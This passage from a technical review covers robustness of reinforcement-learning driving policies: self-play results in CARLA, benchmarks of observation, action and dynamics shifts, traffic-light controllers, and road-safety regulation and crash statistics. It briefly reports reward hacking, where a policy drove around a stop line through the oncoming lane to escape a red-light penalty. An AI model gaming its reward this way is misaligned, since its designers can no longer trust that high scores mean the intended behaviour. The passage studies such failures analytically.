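| LAV | 17 | 99 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 23 | 92 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The two policies are about equally good at avoiding collisions with vehicles. The Transformer lost most of its points by taking wrong turns, getting stuck, and running stop signs and red lights.

The comparison is not a strict replication, because the Tartu policies had smaller networks and much less training, and they had never driven on CARLA's maps. Sisask and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that larger networks made little difference, but they still list longer training and larger models among the possible remedies. Their results show which faults self-play can leave behind when training appears to be working, but can't show that Gigaflow has the same faults.

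One such fault was *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. The simulator penalized a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The Transformer learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. They attribute the rest to a difference in definitions. The cars had crossed the line before the light turned red, but CARLA also penalizes a car that has not fully entered the junction by then. Gigaflow had very few red-light violations with what seems to be a similar reward, and the Tartu researchers can't explain why.

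The policies also relied too heavily on other drivers to make room. Sometimes a policy pulled out to pass a car while another vehicle was approaching. Both braked in time, but then neither moved again. In training, the approaching vehicle would have been a copy of the policy and might have given way, but CARLA's scripted driver did not.

In the training records, a driver's safety depended on the other drivers. In 49 percent of collisions, at least one of the two drivers had a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range, although only about 19 percent of all pairs include such a driver. The other driver's weight made little difference. Gigaflow's long-distance test included no drivers with low collision weights.

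### Hidden steering errors and perfect observations

Success in CARLA also depended on a small disturbance in training. For each vehicle, the program multiplied the policy's steering commands by one number between 0.9 and 1.1 and its acceleration commands by another, without revealing either number to the policy. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Sisask and colleagues give no scores for these policies, so the size of the effect is unknown.

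Gigaflow's network, by contrast, receives the corresponding numbers as inputs. A driver that knows its steering is 10 percent too strong can turn the wheel 10 percent less, but one that doesn't know has to watch where the car goes and correct it. Correcting is more useful when the new vehicle responds in a way that none of the training numbers describes, which may be why hidden variation helped in CARLA. As with the robot arm and the puck, robustness to altered physics made transfer possible, although here only to another simulator.

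The Tartu policies had no comparable preparation for faulty sensors. They receive the exact positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects, including any that a wall would hide from a real camera. The researchers consider this a more fundamental limitation than the driving scores, and say that training must include hidden objects and detection errors before the policies can work in practice. Gigaflow's training includes some noise and shows each driver only the 20 nearest road users, but it does not model one vehicle blocking the view of another. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also leave most of the perception problem to later work.

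### What a count of collisions leaves out

A test in Tartu provides the clearest evidence about the rules a self-play policy has learned. The researchers set up 63 scenes in which one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a stop line. The Transformer drove both cars, which would have collided if neither had changed speed.

There were no collisions, but in 59 percent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, the reverse of what the stop line requires. The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and ran the same scenes again. The yielding changed in only one scene, where the car on the side road now gave way, as it should have when the line was visible. The policy apparently used something other than the lines, such as the cars' positions and speeds, to decide which car would go first.

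Two copies of the policy can use such a rule safely because both follow it. A human driver on the main road would usually expect the other car to wait. In those 59 percent of scenes, the policy's car might therefore pull out from the side road in front of someone who didn't plan to slow down, or it might notice in time and brake. The test can't show which would happen, because the driver who was supposed to have priority was another copy in every scene.

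Results at pedestrian crossings were similarly mixed. When a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, the policy stopped in 39 percent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, the policy stopped before the crossing in 14 percent of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 percent and drove across in front in 15 percent. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths, so they could not step back. A policy can therefore avoid hitting anyone while regularly failing to give pedestrians their right of way.

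Some conventions did emerge without a specific reward. When a car had to turn but began in the wrong lane, it moved to the correct lane first in 127 of 128 scenes. The reward for lane alignment and the risk of hitting neighbouring cars may be enough to teach this, but they don't teach priority at a stop line, because copies of the same policy can avoid collisions equally well whichever car goes first.

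A collision count leaves out who gave way, whether the car obeyed the law, whether it reached its destination, and how much the result depended on the other driver. The last omission is the most serious for a policy that will drive among people. More kilometres of self-play would reduce the uncertainty about collisions between copies of the policy, but would provide no evidence about encounters with someone who follows the highway code.

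### Human models and scripted traffic

One remedy is to keep the policy's habits close to those of people. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, begin with a model that has learned from recorded human driving to assign a probability to each of 200 short movements. Their self-play policy then trains on

task reward + α × ln π_ref(a | s)

where π_ref(a | s) is the probability that the human model gives to the policy's chosen movement. A movement with a probability of 50 percent adds −0.7α, and one with a probability of 1 percent adds −4.6α. A second penalty, β times the KL divergence between the policy and the human model, discourages differences across the whole range of possible movements. This second penalty did most of the work in their experiments.

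The team tested the policy on a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Compared with plain self-play, the overall realism score rose from 0.710 to 0.741, and the average distance between the recorded paths and the closest simulated ones fell from 12.7 to 4.1 metres. The collision rate hardly changed, going from 3.8 to 3.6 percent. Self-play policies with nearly the same collision rate can therefore drive in very different ways.

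Realism has its own weaknesses as a measure. Chang and colleagues point out that the benchmark penalizes a car for safely going straight on if the recorded driver turned into a car park. If sensor errors make a recorded car appear to crash, the benchmark gives a higher score to a policy that repeats the crash. It also doesn't test whether the policy gives way to a person who insists on priority.

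Another remedy is to add drivers that are not copies of the learning policy, so that it can't rely on every other car to share its habits. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Applied Intuition that does this without human driving data. Its training worlds mix self-play drivers with scripted cars, which can be cautious or assertive and may change style during an episode. They also contain roadworks, crashed vehicles and pedestrians who cross away from crossings.

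TerraZero scored 94.2 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8, but the team adjusted the policy's driving-style inputs for each benchmark. TerraZero's result is stronger on InterPlan, which turns nuPlan scenes into rare and difficult ones, such as accident sites and overtaking with oncoming traffic. It scored 70.9 there, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier system. Gigaflow has no published InterPlan score.

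The improvement may come from the scripted road users, but Wu and colleagues report no version trained without them. They also acknowledge that InterPlan's scenes resemble the ones in their training worlds, so the policy was tested partly on familiar difficulties. Even so, its score for avoiding at-fault collisions was lower on the larger set of InterPlan scenes (95.5) than on ordinary nuPlan scenes (99.0).

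Wu and colleagues also trained separate policies on different collections of maps. A policy trained in only five synthetic CARLA towns did almost as well in other places as policies trained on hundreds of thousands of real scenes. Policies trained only on maps with right-hand traffic could drive on the left in Singapore. This is good evidence that self-play can prepare a policy for unfamiliar roads, but weaker evidence that it can prepare one for unfamiliar drivers, because in the safety half of the study the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not respond to the policy.

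TerraZero receives exact positions instead of camera images. Its simulator can add noise to the observations, but doesn't by default. A policy trained with the default settings encounters reckless drivers and blocked lanes, but not noisy observations.

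## Whether one kind of robustness brings another

A driving policy trained among reckless drivers might also cope with a faulty radar, even if it never trained with one, because difficult traffic can train it to keep its distance from everything. If robustness often carried over like this, engineers could train for one kind and get others without training for them separately. Several benchmarks now apply different disturbances to the same tasks, so researchers can compare their effects.

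### Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with more than 60 tasks for walking robots, robot arms, mechanical hands and teams of agents. The user chooses a task and adds one or more "disruptors". These can falsify the state or reward that the agent observes, alter its action before it is carried out, or change features of the environment such as gravity, wind or the length of a robot's foot. They can act at every step or only occasionally, either at random or as an adversary. One adversary is a large language model that receives the robot's state and reward and returns a slightly falsified state. It lowered PPO's return on Ant more than uniform random noise did.

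Testing whether one kind of robustness brings another requires a disturbance that the policy did not meet in training. If the disturbance is present in both training and testing, the test measures whether an algorithm can learn to handle a disturbance it practises with.

The next table gives PPO's returns on HalfCheetah under Gaussian noise, as Wibowo and colleagues compile them from the benchmark. Without noise, the return was 5,751.

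| Noise | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| On observations, in testing only | 901 | 616 |
| On actions, in testing only | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| On rewards, in training only | 6,812 | 6,351 |

Observation noise did far more harm than action noise, but noise with the same standard deviation may not disturb both equally, since sensor readings and motor commands are different quantities. The policies trained with noisy rewards outperformed the ordinary one in a test without noise, but with only three training runs per algorithm, that gain could easily be luck.

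These figures cover a single algorithm, so they can't show how algorithms rank. Gu and colleagues tested nine others, but mostly used different disturbances for each group of algorithms. They did compare PCRPO and CRPO, which both try to keep a robot within safety limits, under two kinds of disturbance. On Walker2d, PCRPO held up better than CRPO both when noise was added to the actions and when it was added to the signal that reports safety violations.

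One benchmark comparison comes close to testing whether one kind of robustness brings another. It includes alternating training with learned adversaries, the 2021 defence against false observations, but tests it in tasks where the environment changes instead. In one task, a robot arm opens a door whose distance varies together with the height of its handle. The defence did worse than RSC, an algorithm that two of the benchmark's authors had helped to design for misleading correlations of this sort. All the algorithms were also trained with these changes, and the comparison included no ordinary agent, so it doesn't show whether practice with false observations helped a little or not at all.

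### Five components

Rankings that change with the disturbance are easier to find in RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues for policies that act on camera images. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed its results using their taxonomy, which divides each step of interaction into five components:

- the state in which an episode starts, p(s₀)
- the observation, p(o | s)
- the policy's implementation, π(a | s, o)
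- the dynamics, p(s′ | s, a)
- the reward, p(r | s, a, s′)

The implementation changes if, for example, an engineer stores the network's numbers at lower precision to fit a smaller computer. Further learning also changes the policy, but the taxonomy doesn't count that as a shift. A shift can occur between training and testing, during continued learning, or both. The rule that generates the data has to change. Obstacles that always move one square per step are part of the nominal environment, and a shift occurs only if they start to move differently.

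The table below gives success rates, in percent, for a simulated robot hand under the hardest version of each change. Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training figures from published graphs. The three methods are different ways of learning from images.

| Method | Training | New colours | Moving background and lights | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
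| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1 | 22 |

PIE-G was the most robust of the three to new colours and the least robust to a moved camera. VRL3 did best in training but failed almost completely when the colours changed.

A method that is robust to one change in a component may not be robust to another change in the same component. In the CARLA driving simulator, the method SVEA had a return of about 90 in training and 98 under mild changes of weather and light, but only 3.3 on unfamiliar road layouts with roundabouts and tunnels. DrQ had the lowest training return of seven methods, 38, but the highest on the new layouts, 16. The taxonomy counts both weather and layout as part of the starting state, so a claim of robustness to "changes in the starting state" would hide this difference.

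Wibowo and colleagues also ran their own experiments on a 30-by-30 grid, where an agent that sees only nearby squares must reach a goal and avoid obstacles. They used DQN, PPO and A2C, another standard algorithm. After 250 episodes they changed one component and continued training for 150 more. The table gives the percentage success rate over the last 50 episodes, averaged over five runs.

| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
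|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 96 | 81 | 73 |
| Start on a different side | 48 | 81 | 62 |
| View shifted by one square | 61 | 65 | 90 |
| Network outputs rounded | 77 | 78 | 83 |
| Obstacles begin to move | 91 | 44 | 40 |
| Different reward values | 68 | 61 | 62 |

A developer would choose DQN after testing only moving obstacles, but PPO after testing only the shifted view. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The agents also kept learning after the change, so the results in the table measure recovery, which matters less for a car whose policy stays fixed after it leaves the factory.

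The team reports that the immediate effect of each change is never more than 2 percentage points. But their success rate is a running average over 50 episodes, so one new episode can't move it by more than 2 points, even if the policy has collapsed. DQN's rate fell by exactly 2 points after the start moved, which means that all five runs failed their first episode from the new side.

Wibowo and colleagues then classified eleven published studies, none of which had tested a change in the observation or in the policy's implementation. They chose the studies as illustrations and don't claim that such tests are missing elsewhere. The attacks on Atari images and robots' readings, for example, test changes in the observation. The result also depends on the classification, which counts a recoloured background as a new starting state because it changes the scene rather than the camera.

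### Turning one perturbation into another

Moos and colleagues group false observations with altered physics because the two look alike to the agent, whereas in the state-adversarial model false observations leave the true state unchanged. Both descriptions are correct, but the two are equivalent only for one policy at a time, so a method that protects against altered physics may not protect against false observations.

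Noise on actions is the easier case. Let D(ã | a) be the probability that the machine performs ã when the agent commands a. The agent's command then has the same effect as it would under the altered physics

P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ D(ã | a) P(s′ | s, ã), summed over ã

The policy doesn't appear in this formula, so the altered dynamics are the same for every policy, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the policy. This is why Wibowo and colleagues count action noise as a change in dynamics, although Gu and colleagues give it a separate disruptor. A reward that depends on the action performed needs the same adjustment.

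For false observations, suppose that a deterministic policy π receives ν(s) when the true state is s. It then performs π(ν(s)) instead of π(s). One can imagine physics in which the correct command has the effect of the wrong one:

P̃(s′ | s, π(s)) = P(s′ | s, π(ν(s)))

The equivalent physics here is defined for a particular policy, so another policy would need different physics. In the merging example, an adversary who reverses the sensor's report lowers G's mean return to −16.8. The equivalent physics makes the car wait when G commands it to merge into a large gap, and merge when G commands it to wait beside a small one. With this physics and a perfect sensor, G again earns −16.8. But W, which always commands the car to wait, also drives into every small gap and earns −16.8, although it earns 4 under the sensor attack. Every policy earns −16.8 under this physics, so training with it could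 not teach a car that ignoring the sensor is a defence against the attack. The link between CVaR and an adversary who changes the probabilities of episodes is more useful here because it holds for every policy.

The designer can remove the dependence on the policy in two ways, but both have drawbacks. The first is to let the altered physics replace any action with any other. This covers all false observations, but it gives the adversary full control of the car. The second is to redefine the state as the true situation together with the sensor reading, so that a faulty sensor is a change in dynamics for every policy. But the agent still receives only the reading, and the robust Bellman equation assumes that the agent knows the whole state. The problem is therefore partially observable, and the agent may need memory.

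The reduction doesn't work in the opposite direction either. A false reading can only make the car choose a different action. It can't make fast driving at the bend more likely to end in a skid, and neither can the adversary of Tessler and colleagues that replaces actions. Training against false observations can therefore leave a car unprepared for ice.

Observations alone may also fail to reveal which component has changed. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that initially starts on the left with probability 0.7. Later, this probability falls to 0.3 and a fault begins to mirror the agent's camera image, so it still sees "left" 70 percent of the time. The agent can discover the fault only when it moves and the image moves the wrong way.

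### Unfamiliar streets and imperfect control

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) test two changes that a real car would meet together, unfamiliar streets and imperfect control. They converted drone recordings from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco into 1,182 scenarios for the nuPlan simulator, with many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's own scenes. They also added random errors to the car's acceleration and steering. These errors were either independent from step to step or correlated over about half a second, which makes the car drift.

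They compared five planners, the programs that choose a car's path. CaRL learned by reinforcement learning, PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules, and the other three learned to imitate human driving, though PLUTO also uses some rules. The table gives scores out of 100 when the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements. "Drift" means correlated errors at the strongest level.

| Planner | nuPlan | nuPlan, drift | New cities | New cities, drift |
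|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 68.6 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 29.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 23.1 |

The planners rank almost the same under drift as in new cities, which suggests that the two kinds of robustness can occur together. But the sample is small, and CaRL is the only planner trained by reinforcement learning. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL learned to recover from mistakes by exploring during training. They also point out that its reward resembles the benchmark's score, and leave open which of these explains its lead.

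That lead comes mostly from CaRL's greater progress. In the new cities, CaRL and PDM-Closed both avoided at-fault collisions in 89 percent of scenarios, but CaRL made 83 percent of the recorded driver's progress and PDM-Closed only 50 percent. When the simulator let the surrounding vehicles react, CaRL avoided at-fault collisions in 84 percent of scenarios and PDM-Closed in 90 percent. PLUTO's overall score rose from 36.7 to 63.0 with reactive traffic, which moved it from fourth place to second. Whether the other cars react can therefore affect the ranking more than whether the steering drifts.

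Robustness to one form of random error also transferred poorly to another. By the team's formulas, the correlated errors were typically about half as large at any moment as the independent ones, yet at the strongest level they lowered every planner's nuPlan score more than the independent ones did. Independent errors largely cancel out, whereas a correlated error keeps turning the wheel in the same direction.

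In tests by Canevaro and colleagues, drift lowered Diffusion Planner's score by 37 points on nuPlan and by 7 in the new cities, and every planner lost a smaller share of its score in the new cities. These results suggest the opposite of the team's claim that the noise compounds the difficulty of new streets. One likely reason for the smaller losses is that the team relaxed the limits in the new cities. A car could leave the drivable area by 3 metres, instead of 0.3, before the program counted a violation. This was reasonable because the original limits lowered the recorded human drivers' score from about 90 to 65, but a 3-metre limit also hides a lot of drift.

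### Four gaps at a traffic light

Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, study programs that control traffic lights. They trained controllers in one simulator and tested them in a second one that stood in for the real world, after adjusting the vehicles so that a policy produced similar travel times in both. They then introduced one kind of difference at a time:

- **Observation:** noisy readings, broken detectors or a shorter detection range.
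- **Action:** a delay before the lights change, or rules that forbid some changes.
- **Dynamics:** heavier vehicles, rain or snow.
- **Reward:** a new goal, such as lower emissions or fewer dangerous encounters.

The benchmark has 33 such settings on ten road networks, and the team tested 18 methods of reducing the loss. Every kind of difference made the untreated controllers perform worse. Delays did the most damage but were among the easiest to correct. Broken detectors did the least damage of the three sensor faults, yet in some settings with broken detectors, even the best method made travel times longer than doing nothing. A large loss of performance is therefore not a sign that it will be hard to repair.

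A formal reduction helps in practice with delays. If the controller decides every 10 seconds and its commands take effect after 20, two earlier commands are always pending. Adding them to the state turns the task back into an ordinary Markov decision process, whatever the policy. The two most effective methods use this idea by predicting the traffic at the moment when a command will take effect. They assumed a delay of 20 seconds and still recovered much of the loss when the real delay was as long as 60. Another method recovered little because it acted on the current traffic, even though it was trained with the delay.

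For observations, too, the best method estimated the true readings rather than learning to ignore the corruption. But for changed dynamics, training on a wide range of conditions worked about as well as estimating the new ones. Al Rafi and colleagues tried each method only on the gap it was meant for, so their results don't show whether a remedy for bad sensors would also help with delays. Even against the same kind of disturbance, a method that helped on one road network could do harm on another, except for delays and forbidden changes.

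### Evidence for carry-over

To find out whether training for one disturbance helps with another, researchers need to train the same algorithm with and without the first disturbance, then test both policies on the second. None of these four benchmarks does this for every pair of disturbances. Some of the earlier experiments do it for one pair, and several found that training for one disturbance helped with the other. Training against an adversary also protected racing cars from random actions, although the ranking of different training methods could reverse. Hoppers trained with altered friction and density withstood other physical changes, and simulated sensor noise helped the robot arm succeed on a real table.

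Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the area-under-the-curve score, use a single uncertainty set to cover physical quantities that change after deployment, errors in a model estimated from data, and the sim-to-real gap. Treating these as one problem is sound because all three change the dynamics, whatever the policy. They report that training with such sets improved results in simulations with altered physics and on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1.

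In most of these cases, both disturbances push the machine off course, so a policy that has learned to correct itself can handle either. Robustness to one disturbance is less likely to carry over to the other when the two call for opposite behaviour. Ignoring the sensor protects the merging car from a false report, but on a wet road the car needs the sensor to find a large gap.

Simulations give stronger evidence that robustness fails to carry over than that it does. One clear failure, such as PIE-G's with the moved camera, is enough to refute the idea that robustness is a single general property. A success supports carry-over only between the two disturbances tested, and even that may not hold on a real machine, because the simulator may have left out something that matters there. The results from the robot arm and the A1 are stronger evidence because they come from real hardware. Relying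 on carry-over is still riskier in a car, which may get its first real test on an icy road with other people on it, than in a robot arm, which can try again if it misses its target.

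## What road-safety rules ask of a driving policy

To sell a driverless car, a company must satisfy a regulator. Regulators ask for test scenarios, written safety arguments and comparisons with a careful human driver, and rarely mention returns or perturbation budgets. The most widely agreed rule is a United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which is stricter about ordinary hazards and faults than about attacks or consistency.

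### The status of the UN regulation

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments negotiate technical rules for vehicles, approved the text in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It held two votes on matching rules because two international agreements cover vehicles. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under the 1958 agreement, a car produced in one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks, while the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

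The version of the rules under the 1958 agreement was still legally a draft when the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July 2026, although press reports called the rules "adopted". The draft becomes Regulation No. 185 unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. A country that objects in time is not bound by it.

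The version under the 1998 agreement is not directly binding. Each country is expected to start its own process for putting some or all of the text into national law, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety agency. The European Union already has rules for fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission amended in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

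### What a manufacturer has to show

The UN rules apply to cars that do all the driving in at least some situations, even if a person must take over in others. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules don't prescribe fixed test procedures.

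It does so in a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides into claims, arguments and evidence. For the merging car, a claim might be that it joins motorways safely in rain. The evidence might be several thousand simulated merges. The argument would have to explain why those merges represent real ones, perhaps by comparing the simulator's friction with measurements from a wet test track.

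Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the provisions on testing. The manufacturer must test three kinds of situation:

- nominal situations, meaning ordinary driving
- critical situations, which require prompt action to avoid or soften a crash
- failure situations, in which a fault such as a broken sensor impairs the system

It must also define its *operational design domain* (the roads, weather and other conditions the system is designed for) and set measurable targets for how much of that domain the tests cover. Assessors then judge the results from simulation, test tracks and real roads together. The provisions Foretellix quotes require a case covering the range of conditions, but they don't exclude miles driven as evidence. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring that range, says that miles driven are not evidence.

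After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its cars and report what it finds. In March, the working group's Japanese co-chair told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026).

The provisions call for "reasonable" coverage but don't fix an amount, and in April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on this. One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain para. 8.3.2.1.2* (2026), says that coverage should include the operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and rules of the road, and that none of these is enough alone. Including road rules matters for self-play policies like the Tartu one, which avoided collisions but gave way to the wrong car. Another proposal would have manufacturers justify the number of scenarios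 they chose, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain para. 7.3.2.14* (2026) notes that the drafters removed references to statistical methods for assessing sample size. Under this wording, a manufacturer could argue that 200 tests of a manoeuvre are enough, although 200 successes in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1.5 percent.

The regulation therefore comes closest to requiring robustness to ordinary disturbances and faults, along with good performance on real roads. It lets the manufacturer decide how to summarise the results, so it doesn't require a low spread of returns or good worst-case performance over an uncertainty set.

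Real-road results also may not carry over to new places. *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, argues that tests in Greenwich and Coventry can't justify approving a route in Milton Keynes where the system has never driven, and recommends doing much of the testing on the actual route. In *Shift & Drift*, planners' scores fell sharply in new cities, which supports this caution, although those tests were in simulation.

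### Hazards without a fault

A car can be dangerous even when every part works as intended. ISO 21448, the international standard for *safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards from the limits of a design, such as low sun dazzling a working camera, and from foreseeable misuse. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. If the merging car's radar misreads 5 percent of gaps, the problem falls under ISO 26262 when the cause is a failed circuit, and under ISO 21448 when the radar is working and the cause is spray from lorries.

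Policy W is also a hazard on the wet road without any fault in the system, because stopping at the end of the slip road is the wrong decision. Under ISO 21448, engineers should look for such scenarios, reduce the risk from the ones they know about, and search for dangerous ones they haven't yet thought of. This is close to robustness against altered physics and unfamiliar conditions, although an uncertainty set contains only the changes its designer included.

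The standard leaves cyberattacks to other rules, as does BSI's separate standard on scenario testing for motorways, *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*. The BSI standard also excludes misuse. A merging policy could therefore pass every scenario chosen under these two standards without being tested against an adversary.

### Where the law puts attacks

UN Regulation No. 155, the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to assess the risks of attack, protect the vehicle, test those protections and watch for new threats. Its list of threats, which includes forged messages and data tampering, concentrates on ways into the vehicle, such as communication links, software updates and external connections.

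Regulation No. 155 is the vehicle rule closest to adversarial robustness, but it mostly concerns whether an attacker can gain access to the vehicle's systems. Studies of attacks on Atari and driving policies assume that an attacker can already alter the observations, and they measure the resulting damage. The regulation sets no perturbation budget and prescribes no such test. Secure software also can't keep a misleading mark painted on the road from deceiving the car, since the car's own camera would deliver the false information.

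The European Commission's vehicle regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), also has separate headings for nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and another for cybersecurity.

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act explicitly uses the word "robustness". It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It covers adversarial examples and poisoned training data under cybersecurity. The Act therefore treats much of what reinforcement-learning researchers call adversarial robustness as cybersecurity, and uses "robustness" to mean something closer to tolerance of noise and faults. The article also requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, which would rule out a car that gets steadily worse after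 an update but doesn't limit how much results may vary from one drive to the next.

Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved cars, because the Act exempts products under the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of its requirements. Instead, the Act obliges the Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A manufacturer can't satisfy the vehicle rules by declaring that its policy meets Article 15.

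### A careful and competent driver

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard similar to the UN regulation's. The government must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer. A vehicle must also be able to drive itself legally, which the Act defines as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

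This standard comes closest to performance on real roads. It doesn't specify how a policy achieves that performance, so a policy with highly variable returns could qualify if its bad episodes were only slow and inconvenient. A careful driver would also be expected to cope with rain and a dirty windscreen, but there is no obvious human equivalent of an attack that slightly shifts every sensor reading to cause a crash. The standard therefore offers little help in deciding how large a shift a policy should withstand.

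Under the legal requirement, a driving policy must also do more than avoid collisions. The Tartu policy's disregard for stop lines would not be lawful merely because the other car always cooperated.

### How far a car must drive without an incident

To compare a car with any human standard, an engineer needs a rate of incidents and some idea of its uncertainty. Suppose that incidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per kilometre. The probability of having none in n kilometres is

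e^(−rn)

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so

upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/n

To support a claim of at most one incident per 3 million km, a company therefore needs to drive about 9 million km without an incident. If incidents occur, it has to drive further to support the same claim.

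| Incidents during the test | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 million km |
| 1 | 14.2 million km |
| 2 | 18.9 million km |
| 3 | 23.3 million km |

One hundred cars that each drive 200 km a day would take about 15 months to cover 9 million km. They would probably have at least one incident in that distance unless they were much safer than claimed. A fleet with a true rate of one incident per 9 million km, three times better than claimed, would have only a 37 percent chance of finishing the test without an incident. Even at one incident per 30 million km, the chance would be 74 percent.

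The calculation also requires the same conditions throughout. If only 1 percent of the distance was in snow, the company has driven just 90,000 km in snow, which supports a claim of at most one incident per 30,000 km there. Kilometres driven before a software update count towards the new version only if the update hasn't made the car less safe. Gigaflow's 3 million km between incidents can't replace kilometres on real roads either, because the conditions differ.

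Checking a death rate requires driving much farther. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the American rate, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

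### Evidence from a driverless fleet

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven far enough for useful comparisons with human drivers on less severe crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) covers about 91 million km driven without a human behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025.

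Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than the human benchmark, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 99 percent. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. The reduction was 96 percent for reported-injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. The comparison counts all crashes, regardless of fault, which avoids the dispute over blame that complicates Gigaflow's results.

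This is much stronger evidence about ordinary driving than any simulator test, though the researchers work for Waymo and the human figures depend on police records. It also has limits that matter for the legal standards. The human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, so beating it doesn't establish that a car matches a careful and competent driver. The comparison covers surface streets, so it can't support a claim about motorway merging. And at the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 56.7 million miles of human driving would lead to about 0.6 deaths, too few to conclude much about the safest or most dangerous fleets.

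The results describe a complete vehicle with its sensors, maps, software and operating rules, and do not measure the robustness of reinforcement learning. Waymo does not present its system as a policy trained only by reinforcement learning. A company with a different system would have to gather results from its own kilometres of driving.

### Why an attack has no crash rate

An adversarial test gives the probability of a crash once an attack is under way. To turn this into crashes per kilometre, one would need to know how often attacks happen:

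crashes from attacks per km = attacks per km × probability of a crash in an attack

IGCARL crashed in 12.8 percent of simulated left turns under the strongest attack budget tested. One attack on such a turn every million kilometres would add one crash per 7.8 million km, and one every thousand kilometres would add one per 7,800 km. An engineer can't choose between these figures from the test, because how often attacks happen depends on other people's motives and opportunities, and may rise once an attacker finds a method that works. The crash probability is also uncertain, since a better attack could raise it.

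We also can't learn how a policy handles attacks from a low crash rate if no attacks took place. Even if Policy G merged a billion times without a crash on a dry road with a perfect sensor, we would not know its losses to an adversary.

Attacks also break the assumption that incidents are independent. One car's burst tyre doesn't cause another's, but thousands of cars may run the same policy, and perturbations can transfer even between different policies. Someone who finds a false observation that works on one car could use it against many on the same day, even if the fleet has had an excellent record for years.
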